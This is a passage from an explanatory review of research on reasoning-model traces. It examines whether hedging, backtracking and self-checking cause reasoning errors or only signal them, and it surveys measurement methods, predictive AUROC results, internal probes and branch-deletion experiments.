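# Whether hedging, backtracking and self-checking cause reasoning errors or only reveal them

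## Reasoning traces and four ways a behaviour can be linked to failure

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. This writing, called a reasoning trace, often reads like a person thinking aloud, with the model trying a method, expressing doubt about it, going back, and checking a sum. Attempts with more doubt and revision tend to end in wrong answers more often, but the doubt may not cause the errors. A model may hedge because the question is hard for it or because it has already made a mistake, in which case the hedge accompanies the failure without causing it. Researchers disagree about whether hedging, backtracking and self-checking cause reasoning errors, reveal them, correct them or are unrelated to them.

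### Attempts and how researchers grade them

A reasoning model's output consists of a trace, enclosed in special markers, followed by a final answer. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) notes that large models often go on reasoning after they have reached a first result. *ReflCtrl* (2025) gives a typical example from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model. The question asks how much a woman earns each day if her ducks lay 16 eggs, she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model correctly gets $18, writes that it will double-check its steps, repeats the subtraction, and then does the same calculation a third time with letters in place of the numbers. It gets $18 every time.

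Models pick each next word partly at random, so the same question yields different traces and sometimes different answers. An attempt is one trace and its final answer, and researchers usually sample several per question. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) sampled 100 attempts from the open model Qwen3-8B at each of 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. The model got 73.2% of its attempts right on the 2024 problems and 64.5% on the 2025 problems. Researchers can also use repeated attempts to estimate item difficulty, which is how likely a given model is to fail a given question, regardless of the result of any one attempt.

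In Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's set-up, a program grades each attempt only by its last boxed answer, which it strips of commas and dollar signs and compares with the answer key. An attempt therefore counts as a failure if it reaches the right number halfway through and then abandons it, and as a success if a faulty argument happens to end in the right number.

### The three behaviours

Hedging is wording that expresses doubt, such as "Maybe the two events are independent." Backtracking is withdrawing a step or abandoning an approach, then continuing from an earlier point, as in "Substitution leads nowhere, so back to the original equation." Self-checking is rereading, recomputing or testing something already written, as in "With x = 4, the left side is 12 − 5 = 7, as required."

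A single sentence can hedge, self-check and backtrack: "Hmm, I'm not sure 7 × 17 is 129; multiplying again gives 119, so I'll drop the 129 and restart from the line before." Each behaviour can also occur without the others. A model can check a result in a confident tone, drop an approach without expressing doubt, or write "maybe" and carry on as before. Hedging is a matter of wording, so deleting a "maybe" may leave the argument intact, whereas deleting a recomputation removes part of the calculation.

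Researchers have not settled on terms for these behaviours. The most common umbrella term is "reflection". Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, object that it lumps together checking a result, finding the cause of an error, considering alternatives and changing strategy. They instead sort the steps of a trace into seventeen categories.

### Counting by keyword

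The easiest way to count the behaviours is to search traces for words from a fixed list. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses nine "epistemic tokens": "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might" and "check". A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a model writes.

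They built the list with OpenAI's GPT-5 as a judge. GPT-5 first picked out correct attempts in which the model had gone wrong, noticed, and corrected itself. It then separated corrections that followed concrete evidence of error, such as an impossible negative angle, from those that began with only a suspicion. The second group contained 782 attempts from four reasoning models, and GPT-5 extracted the few words that expressed the doubt in each. "Wait" appeared in 73.0% of cases, "maybe" in 32.9%, "actually" in 12.4% and "check" in 10.5%. The other five words each appeared in under 9%, with "alternatively" the least common at 1.2%.

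Every one of those attempts ended in a correct answer, so the list may omit wording typical of unproductive doubt. It also mixes different behaviours. "Maybe" hedges, "check" announces a check, "alternatively" often opens a new approach, and "wait" can introduce any of these or describe passengers at a bus stop in a word problem. Kim and colleagues present the tokens as practical proxies that do not cover every expression of uncertainty. When they blocked all nine, the models sometimes wrote "hold on", "suppose" or "another way to see this" instead, so a count of the original tokens would have missed the doubt that remained in those traces.

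Other word lists have different flaws. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searches for about seventeen expressions, but "wait" makes up about 97.2% of the hits in text from the DeepSeek-R1 model, so the search mostly counts "wait" there. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), which uses its list to penalize reflection in training, reports "but" and "however" among the common reflection words of some models, though both are also common in ordinary argument. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, concluded that a fixed list misses phrases specific to each model, and built separate dictionaries of hedging and checking words from 90 traces per model.

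*ReflCtrl* tests how well keywords identify reflection by comparing a short list ("wait", "let me check", "double-check", "alternatively") with a judge model's labels on 28,413 steps. The judge accepted 64.8% of the steps that the list flagged, and the list caught 59.0% of the steps that the judge marked as the start of a reflection. The two agreed on 87.3% of all steps, but most steps contain no reflection, so a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed with the judge on 82.7%. Some of the disagreement arises because the judge marked only the first step of each stretch of reflection, while the list flagged every step in it that contained a keyword.

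*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports a better figure under a more lenient standard. In a manual audit of 100 pattern matches, 94% were genuine correction or recalculation, and the rest were phrases like "let me rewrite". The audit covered only matches, so it gives no estimate of what the pattern missed. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) calls phrase counting a surface measure and uses it to compare conditions, not to count real revisions.

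### Counting with a judge model

The alternative is to have a second language model read the trace and label it. This judge can catch a correction that contains no tell-tale word, but its counts depend on its instructions. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts any explicit admission of error as backtracking, and also "Hold on, let me re-read the problem". *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) instructs the judge not to confuse minor arithmetic errors with backtracking, but its definition of backtracking includes correcting a calculation. The sentence about 7 × 17 is clearly backtracking under the first paper's rubric, but a judge following the second paper's prompt could label it either way.

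d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, set a much stricter test. Their judge, GPT-4o, labels a trace as containing a "reasoning shift" only if it has both an explicit cue and a material revision of the earlier plan. Hedges alone do not qualify, doubtful cases count as no shift, and the judge sees at most 4,096 characters of the trace, which hides late revisions in long ones. By this standard 6.31% of traces contain a shift. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi grade severity instead, and at their loosest setting backtracking is nearly universal. At moderate thresholds it appears in 93% to 96% of correct attempts on the 2024 problems, and at a somewhat higher one in 77% to 80%. Different models and problems account for part of the distance between 6% and 96%, but the fall from the mid-nineties to below eighty comes from moving the threshold alone.

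Human annotations do not settle the matter. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On 20 traces, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.79 against the majority vote of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's annotators, while pairs of annotators averaged only 0.42. Chen and colleagues' automated labels reached 0.811 against expert labels over all steps. That figure dropped to 0.594 when every category counted equally, and agreement was poor for several of the rarer kinds of reflection.

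A judge can also have too little of the trace to work with. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), the judge reads one step in isolation and must label it "reflection", "backtracking" or "others", so a step that does several things gets only one label, and the judge may miss an unannounced departure from an earlier plan. With commercial models, researchers often get only a summary of the trace. Pandey and colleagues found no hedging words in 35.4% of such summaries, compared with 17.7% of full traces from other models. Omissions in the summaries probably explain at least some of that gap.

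### What a correlation leaves open

Even perfect counts would not settle the dispute. It can be drawn as a diagram with four boxes, for item difficulty, the state of the attempt, the behaviour and the outcome. An arrow from one box to another means that the first influences the second. The state of the attempt is everything the model has written so far, including any mistakes, together with its internal condition at that point. Arrows run from difficulty to the other three boxes, because a hard question can cause early mistakes, prompt doubt and lead to a wrong final answer. Arrows also run from the state of the attempt to the behaviour and the outcome. The dispute is over whether there is an arrow from the behaviour to the outcome.

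Some evidence supports the less contentious arrows. In *ReflCtrl*, the average reflection rate was 37.5% on questions the model usually failed and 25.8% on those it found easy. Here too, the definition of reflection matters. *First Try Matters* (2025) counts the answers a model proposes after its first, and finds more of them on easier benchmarks. For the model's internal state, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found a pattern of internal activity that tracks a model's confidence. Changing this pattern changed the probability that the model would backtrack.

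Difficulty and state are therefore potential confounders, meaning that they may influence both the behaviour and the outcome, and so link the two even if the behaviour has no effect on the outcome. Comparing several attempts by one model at the same question holds difficulty fixed but not state, since one attempt may contain an early error that another does not.

Two probabilities make the distinction exact. P(correct | behaviour) is the share of correct answers among attempts in which the behaviour happened to occur. P(correct | do(behaviour)), in a notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the share there would be if someone made the behaviour occur while leaving everything before it alone. Write B for the behaviour, d for a level of difficulty and s for a state just before the point in question. If d and s capture all the confounders, then, summing over every combination of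 d and s:

P(correct | B) = Σ P(correct | B, d, s) × P(d, s | B)

P(correct | do(B)) = Σ P(correct | B, d, s) × P(d, s)

The two lines differ only in how they weight situations. The first gives extra weight to situations that tend to provoke the behaviour, so if those are mostly bad, the result is low even when the behaviour does no harm. The second weights situations by how common they are overall. The causal effect of the behaviour is P(correct | do(behaviour)) minus P(correct | do(no behaviour)).

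d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's results show how far apart the two can be. In mathematics, their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right in 14.4% of attempts that contained a shift and 32.7% of those that did not. When they ran the model again with a sentence telling it to reconsider, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second result is only a rough stand-in for do(behaviour). A prompted second pass is a different thing from a shift that arises unprompted midway through a trace. Still, nobody could have predicted the rise from the observational figures.

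### Four hypotheses

Kim and colleagues define a reasoning state as the question plus every token so far, and the probabilities for the model's next token depend only on that state. In principle, this allows a cleaner test. An experimenter can stop a trace just before a hedge or a check and let the model continue many times from the same state, sometimes with the behaviour and sometimes without. The continuations with the behaviour should end in wrong answers more often if it causes errors, and about equally often if it only reveals them.

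| Hypothesis | Why the behaviour goes with failure | Accuracy after removal, with everything earlier unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Uncertainty or an earlier mistake produces both | Stays the same |
| Cause of error | The behaviour leads the model away from a correct answer | Rises |
| Repair | The behaviour occurs where there is something to fix | Falls |
| No effect | The behaviour is a habit, and any link with failure is incidental | Stays the same |

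The repair hypothesis is consistent with a correlation between backtracking and failure, just as medicine can work even though people who take it are sicker on average than people who don't. If a model backtracks mainly after mistakes and fixes only some of them, the attempts where it backtracks will still fail more often than attempts that never went wrong.

If hedging is a symptom of failure, or a habit with no effect, removing it should not change the outcome. If it is a symptom, an observer can use it to infer something about the state of the attempt, and so about the likely outcome. If it is a habit, it should occur about equally often at comparable points in sound and unsound attempts, and a raw correlation with failure would have to come from something else, such as hard questions producing longer traces that contain more of every behaviour. Cheng and colleagues report a pattern that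 could fit either explanation. Across three models, about 87% of attempts contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times on average.

What happens around a behaviour is weaker evidence of its effect than it seems. *First Try Matters* classifies each reflection by whether the model's current answer goes from wrong to right, goes from right to wrong, or stays the same. When the answer goes from wrong to right, the reflection will often have fixed the error, but the model might have found it a few lines later anyway. Only a comparison with the same attempt without the reflection could rule that out. *ReBeCA* (2026), a causal study of models revising their own answers, adopts a similar standard, under which directing the model to emphasize a pattern should change the outcome if the pattern really matters.

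A single hypothesis doesn't have to fit every instance of a behaviour. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that at moderate thresholds the first backtrack came earlier in correct attempts than in wrong ones, after about 2,000 words rather than 3,000 on the 2024 problems. In the last twentieth of the trace, the chance that a step was a backtrack was 4% to 5% in correct attempts and 21% to 25% in wrong ones. An early, isolated backtrack may well be a repair, and a late cluster a symptom of reasoning that has already gone wrong, but these observations of timing don't prove either reading. An experiment that removes every backtrack and finds no average change could still be combining some that help with some that harm.

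### Detecting failure and preventing it

Researchers who want to use the behaviours as a warning usually report an AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, three correct attempts might contain 0, 1 and 4 hedges and two incorrect ones 3 and 6, with fewer hedges giving a higher score. Of the six pairs of a correct and an incorrect attempt, the score puts five in the right order. It fails only for the pair where the correct attempt has 4 hedges and the incorrect one has 3, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. The rank formula in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) gives the same result. When all five attempts are ranked from the lowest score to the highest, the correct ones hold places 2, 4 and 5, which add up to 11. Subtracting 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 leaves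 5, and dividing by the six pairs gives 5/6.

Pandey and colleagues score a trace by dividing its number of hedging words by one more than its number of checking words. Across seven models and three benchmarks, this ratio averages an AUROC of 0.75. Attempts with no hedging words, about a quarter of the total, were right 96.1% of the time. A manual review of the 54 apparent failures among them found that eight were real mistakes by the model and 46 came from faulty answer keys, format mismatches or ambiguous questions. These figures pool different questions, so easy questions may account for much of the success.

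The signal is also weak or inconsistent in some settings. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examines hedging in models' answers rather than their traces and reports an AUROC of 0.56. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an Apple model that runs on the user's device and found no low-compute signal from a single attempt that worked on both factual and reasoning questions.

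An AUROC measures how well a behaviour separates failed from successful past attempts, and it would be just as high whether the behaviour caused the failures or was only a symptom of them. That is enough for someone who only wants to know which answers to distrust, but a developer who wants fewer wrong answers needs to know which it is. Training a model not to hedge should raise accuracy if hedging causes errors, but if hedging is only a symptom, the same training leaves the errors in place and removes the warning.

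## The view that the behaviours are symptoms of uncertainty

According to the symptom hypothesis, a model expresses doubt in its writing because it is already uncertain. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A single token gets nearly all of the probability when one continuation is clearly best, but otherwise many tokens share it, and words such as "maybe" and "wait" become likely. If this is correct, written doubt should predict failure. Measures of uncertainty that ignore the wording should also predict it, some of them before the first hedge appears.

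### Trace length and forking tokens

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, scored attempts by length alone, treating longer traces as less confident. They tested six reasoning models, all versions of Qwen2.5, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. They used 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, which range from trivia and medical exams to guessing a person's income bracket from census data. For comparison, they asked the models to state how confident they were. They also counted six expressions in the traces: "maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or". The table gives average AUROCs for the larger models and for a Qwen2.5 model without reasoning training.

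| Model | Trace length | Six expressions | Stated confidence | Length plus stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.573 | 0.581 | 0.679 | 0.673 |
| iw-SFT | 0.756 | 0.738 | 0.710 | 0.771 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.743 | 0.734 | 0.691 | 0.760 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.709 | 0.713 | 0.676 | 0.732 |
| R1-Distill | 0.679 | 0.677 | 0.661 | 0.721 |

In the model without reasoning training, length is only slightly better than guessing. In the reasoning models, it does at least as well as stated confidence, and the two together do better than either alone. Counting particular words does about as well as length. However, as printed in the paper's appendix, the search pattern for "or" also matches the end of "for" and "factor", so the count partly measures the amount of text.

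Devic and colleagues explain the success of length through "forking tokens", the term *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) uses for tokens at points where the model could easily have continued differently. The measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible next tokens. It is 0 when one token is certain and about 1.39 when four are equally likely. For each token, the researchers averaged the entropy at the places where it occurred and kept the 50 tokens with the highest averages in each dataset.

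In two reasoning models, the number of forking tokens in a trace correlated closely with its length (median rank correlation above 0.8). In OpenThinker2, counting them gave an average AUROC of 0.738, against 0.728 for length in the same runs. The best single word in each dataset reached 0.724 on average, and in seven of the ten datasets that word was "maybe". The researchers picked each word after seeing which answers were right, so the 0.724 is somewhat inflated.

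However, high entropy can reflect uncertainty about the next word rather than about the answer. Skywork-OR1's list has "Are", "Could", "outline" and "Yeah" near the top, while "wait" is 33rd and "maybe" is 43rd. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help to plan a solution. In an example from *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), an entropy-based method flags a choice between "company" and "company's".

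### Adjusting for difficulty and for training

Harder questions may simply need more steps. To check this, Devic and colleagues ran OpenThinker2 on 10,000 mathematics problems with difficulty levels assigned by another language model. They computed the AUROC for length separately within each level, merging the four easiest, and it was above chance in every group. This narrows the range of difficulty but doesn't hold it fixed, because the levels don't measure how often OpenThinker2 fails each problem, and the comparison is still between attempts at different problems.

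Training could also produce the link. Many developers train reasoning models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at a question and rewards those that do better than the group's average. The original version divides each attempt's contribution by its length. A wrong attempt of 4,000 tokens therefore gets a quarter of the per-token penalty of a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens, which may teach a model to write longer answers when it is going to fail.

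A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each version. After 192 steps, the average AUROC of length had risen from 0.558 to 0.585 with the division and to 0.591 without it. So the link can appear without the bias, although a gain of three points is small. Skywork-OR1 is better evidence, because its developers also removed the division and length still has an AUROC of 0.709.

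Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training fundamentally changes the relation between length and correctness. Althoubi (2026) disputes this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace from the same weights, so Althoubi could switch reasoning on and off without changing anything else. Althoubi tested Qwen3 models of two sizes in both modes, two other reasoning models, and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning training.

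On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, length had a mean AUROC of 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. Gemma-3-27B had the highest value, 0.929. Althoubi had predicted in writing that the reasoning models would show the stronger link. The Gemma results matter most here because Qwen3 has been trained to reason, even if its traces are switched off.

Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. Length had AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, which dominate Devic and colleagues' datasets. Format can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA uses free-form answers and Devic and colleagues still found that length's AUROC rose from 0.608 in the standard model to between 0.75 and 0.85 in the large reasoning models. The difference probably depends more on how much working a model writes out. A standard model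 works through a competition problem step by step but just answers a trivia question, while a reasoning model deliberates over both. If so, reasoning training extends the link between length and failure to more tasks but doesn't create it.

### Whether hedging is only length

Longer traces contain more words of every kind, including hedges. Althoubi counted hedging expressions in Qwen3-8B's attempts at MATH-500 and got an AUROC of 0.807. He then scored each attempt by the difference between its hedge count and the count predicted from its length. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the count by length instead gave 0.611. Althoubi concludes that hedge counts are a proxy for length, and that this is why Devic and colleagues' word counts did so well.

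This result is a serious problem for the symptom view, but it comes from one model on one benchmark. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) found the opposite on H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles. With length, puzzle and model held constant, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hedging markers per 1,000 characters than right ones. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models rather than repeated attempts by the same model. On a second task, involving logical relations, the wrong traces stood out for repetition instead.

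Adjusting for length can also remove some of the real signal, because uncertainty may make a model both hedge and reason for longer. A long trace would then be partly a result of the uncertainty.

The choice of measure matters when uncertainty is estimated from token probabilities. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) examined a score based on the least confident stretch of a trace, using 16 attempts at each of 500 problems. Once trace length was accounted for, the score contained no information about correctness. A longer trace has more chances of a low point, so its minimum tends to be lower by chance alone.

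Averages are less affected by length. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared only traces of similar length, from three recent reasoning models with 24 to 31 billion parameters. With this restriction, the AUROC of length fell from 0.686 to 0.524, as expected, but that of average entropy fell only from 0.673 to 0.658. Failing attempts therefore involve more uncertainty per token, as well as being longer. It is less clear whether they also contain more written doubt for their length.

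### Which words go with wrong answers

In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) looked for words associated with wrong answers, without choosing the words beforehand. They used reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from early 2025. The models got about 70% of the 4,428 competition problems in Omni-MATH right, and about 9% of the 2,088 expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam. For each common word, the researchers divided the accuracy of traces containing it by the overall accuracy. The average ratio was 0.59 for "complexity", 0.67 for "guess", 0.70 for "stuck" and 0.72 for "hard".

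Conventional hedges were much less informative. The share of sentences containing a word from a standard hedging list correlated with accuracy at −0.24 and −0.14 on Omni-MATH, and at −0.10 and −0.04 on the harder benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, where the last figure is compatible with zero. The list includes "should", "would" and "mainly", which often express no doubt. Length predicted failure only on Omni-MATH.

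A model that writes "stuck" has probably already run into trouble, which fits the symptom view. However, the 25 words most consistently tied to failure also include "four", "per" and "positions". These words more likely mark topics the models find hard, and "complexity" may too. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues warn that the markers may simply be more common on harder problems. The median share of hedged sentences was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on the harder benchmark.

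Pandey and colleagues use a hedge-to-verify ratio, h / (v + 1) for h hedges and v checks. Six hedges give a ratio of 2 with two checks and 1 with five. More checks lower the ratio because a doubt the model goes on to check is treated as less worrying than one it leaves open. In the four models with full traces, the ratio had an average AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.674 for length. Over all seven models, adding stated confidence to the ratio raised the average by four points to 0.790, higher than the 0.741 for semantic entropy, a method that compares the meanings of ten sampled answers.

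The ratio beats length by nine points, so it is probably not just a proxy for length. But longer traces contain more hedges and more checks, so dividing one by the other cancels some of the effect of length, and the improvement may come from that rather than from checks settling doubts. Traces without hedges are almost always right, except in Gemini 2.5 Flash, where only seven summaries contained no hedge and four of those seven had the right answer.

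If written doubt is a symptom of uncertainty, many failing attempts don't show it. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) describes "committed" failures, in which a model can repeat the same wrong answer across attempts. *Wrong with Confidence* includes questions that didn't say what they were about, so any answer required a guess. The models hedged in 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Those figures come from final answers, where hedging may work differently than in traces. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which expressions of doubt did not reliably track a model's certainty.

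### Signals inside the model

The symptom view is better supported if signs of failure appear before any written doubt. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) followed token-level uncertainty through the traces of five small models, some with reasoning training and some without. They trained a classifier to tell correct traces from incorrect ones by how uncertainty changed, using features such as its early level and how steadily it fell. On grade-school mathematics problems, the AUROC reached 0.807 with whole traces and 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens. Uncertainty fell more steeply in correct traces. Results on logic puzzles were much less consistent, with some models close to chance.

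In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) directly compared a model's internal state with its text. They trained a probe on 100 mathematics problems to predict whether an attempt would end in a wrong answer. A probe is a simple classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes internally at a given token. On 200 other problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.953 for Qwen2.5-3B, a small standard model that reasons step by step when asked.

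After only the first step of reasoning, the probe reached 0.787 (95% confidence interval 0.634 to 0.840), while a classifier that read the text of that step reached 0.590. Hedging appeared in at most 1% of attempts, and the model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right. So something that predicts failure can exist without any written doubt, as the symptom view requires, but this model rarely expressed the doubt that the view treats as a symptom.

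Yuan and colleagues also compared attempts at the same problem, sampling five attempts at each of 50 problems and keeping the problems with both right and wrong answers. On average, the probe scored wrong attempts 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher than right ones across four standard models, according to the paper's table, though its text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83. For the one reasoning model they tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, right attempts scored 0.30 standard deviations higher, but with only 14 problems this could easily be noise. The probe's high AUROC across problems may therefore be largely due to differences in problem difficulty, as other work on probes also suggests.

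They then tried to use the signal to correct the reasoning, in four ways:

- **Steering.** They subtracted the probe's "error" direction from the model's internal state h as it wrote, using h′ = h − α(h · w)w, where w is the direction with length 1 and α sets the strength. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 points.
- **Selection.** They sampled 12 attempts and kept the one with the lowest error score. The 3-billion-parameter model got 62% right this way, against 75% with a majority vote. At least one of the 12 attempts was right on 88% of problems.
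- **Revision.** Asking the models to revise every answer cost 3 points. Asking only when the answer was actually wrong gained 1.
- **Patching.** They mixed internal states from a correct attempt into a new one. With an equal mix, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal, but their experiments don't fully support this. Selecting among attempts doesn't change the reasoning within them, so its failure shows only that the probe is bad at ranking attempts at the same problem. Patching made the output incoherent, which leaves open what a cleaner edit would do. One version of the patching experiment raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47% by subtracting the error direction. Those percentages are consistent with five and seven correct answers out of fifteen, so the increase isn't evidence that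 the edit works, but a test that small could also miss a real effect.

Editing a probe's direction has a more general problem. Training a probe finds whatever direction best predicts failure, but the model's later computation may not use that direction. Braun and colleagues instead built directions from the model's internal representations of words for doubt and certainty. Adding one of these directions to the internal state could make a model hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions. This is good evidence that internal uncertainty can produce written doubt, as the symptom view says, but it doesn't show how the written doubt affects the reasoning that follows.

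### Why prediction cannot settle the matter

Correlations between hedging and failure are weak evidence about whether hedging causes errors, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that half of a model's attempts are in a shaky state and half in a steady one, and that it hedges in 75% of shaky attempts and 25% of steady ones. The table gives failure rates for three possible worlds. In all three, hedging has no effect on the failure rate of steady attempts.

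| World | Steady attempts | Shaky, with hedging | Shaky, without hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging has no effect | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Hedging does harm | 26% | 58% | 42% |
| Hedging helps | 14% | 62% | 78% |

In all three worlds, exactly 50% of hedged attempts and 30% of unhedged attempts fail, and hedging predicts failure with an AUROC of about 0.60. Someone who could see which attempts were shaky could tell the worlds apart by comparing hedged and unhedged attempts among the shaky ones. Existing probes would need to be much better at separating attempts at the same question to allow this comparison.

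If failure is partly predictable after 300 tokens or a single step, later hedging can't be the source of all the risk, but it may still increase or reduce it.

The failed corrections in Yuan and colleagues' work don't settle this either, because none of them added or removed a hedge while leaving the rest of the attempt unchanged. Even if a "wait" begins as a symptom, it becomes part of the input to every later step and can send the model back to a sound result or a mistaken one. Some researchers go further and argue that doubt has no effect unless it is written down.

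## The view that the behaviours cause errors

When a language model backtracks, it adds a sentence withdrawing the earlier step, but it cannot erase that step from the text it uses to compute every later token. On the causal view, the rejected text leads the model to return to the same method or repeat the same mistake. If so, attempts with more revision should fail more often, because they contain more rejected text.

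### Review and failed steps in ten models

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* They collected traces from ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, three sizes of Qwen3 and two of GPT-oss, OpenAI's open model. Each model made 16 attempts at each of 300 American competition problems from the HARP dataset and each of the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

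Their first measure, the Review Ratio, is the share of a trace's characters in passages of review, which reread, check, restate or withdraw earlier material without producing anything new for later steps. The measure therefore combines self-checking with backtracking. The researchers split each trace at phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and a judge model labelled every chunk as progress or review. On 30 traces they labelled by hand, the judge mislabelled review as progress in 10.2% of the text and progress as review in 1.2%.

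The second measure is the Failed-Step Fraction, the share of a trace's reasoning steps that belong to abandoned attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted each trace into a graph with one node per step and coloured the steps in those attempts. A trace with 20 steps, five of them on abandoned branches, scores 0.25. Because the measure counts abandoned steps rather than incorrect ones, a trace can score zero and still end in a wrong answer.

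Feng and colleagues controlled for question difficulty by taking each attempt's measures and correctness, subtracting the question's average for each, and correlating the differences. They excluded questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. In most models, longer attempts and those with a higher Review Ratio were more often wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception in mathematics, where its attempts with more review were more often right. Only the Failed-Step Fraction correlated significantly with correctness in all ten models on both datasets, and a higher fraction always went with more errors. The correlations were clearest on the harder mathematics problems. On easier ones, some DeepSeek models did better with more review.

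The Claude result counts against the view that reviewing is harmful in itself. It fits better with the idea that abandoned steps cause the errors, because Claude's attempts also failed more often when they contained more abandoned steps.

However, the Failed-Step Fraction may only reflect how badly the search for an approach has gone, in which case it would predict failure even if rejected text had no influence. Temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, could also contribute to the correlation. For every model except Claude, the 16 attempts were spread over four temperatures, and a high temperature might produce both more wandering and more mistakes. But temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's attempts all used one temperature and showed the same correlation.

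### Choosing among 64 attempts

Feng and colleagues then tried to show that the link is causal. In the first test, they sampled 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and each GPQA-Diamond question, and kept the attempt with the lowest Failed-Step Fraction. On AIME this raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random choice, and it helped every model on both datasets. Choosing by length or by Review Ratio helped most models, but less. (For Claude they reversed the second rule and kept the attempt with the most review.)

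They call this causal evidence because they intervened on the rule for selecting an answer. But, as with Yuan and colleagues' probe, selecting among finished attempts does not change the attempts themselves. The gains confirm that the Failed-Step Fraction predicts which attempts at the same question succeed. This is useful in practice, and the probe did it poorly.

In a repeat of the test on 180 HARP problems, choosing Qwen's shortest attempt, or the one with the least review, reduced its accuracy to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen the problems in training, which would make its shortest attempts unusual. Treating selection results as evidence of causation can therefore mislead, since here it would imply that brevity makes Qwen fail.

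### Deleting a failed branch

The second test does change the text. Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong attempts by DeepSeek R1 and 160 by GPT-oss-120B, all on HARP problems, and had Claude mark where each failed branch began and ended. They then had the model continue from three versions of the trace: one cut just after a failed branch, one cut just before it, and one cut just before it with a short summary of the branch added. They ran each version eight times for the first failed branch in each attempt and eight times for the last, 11,520 continuations in total. The table gives the percentage that ended in the right answer.

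| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch replaced by summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. The standard deviations are between 0.7 and 1.7 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias the reasoning that follows, and that models do not fully "unsee" their mistakes when they backtrack.

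This is much better evidence than the selection test, because the two versions of an attempt are identical up to the start of the branch. But every attempt in the experiment had ended in a wrong answer, and that alone favours the earlier cut.

### Why wrong attempts favour an earlier cut

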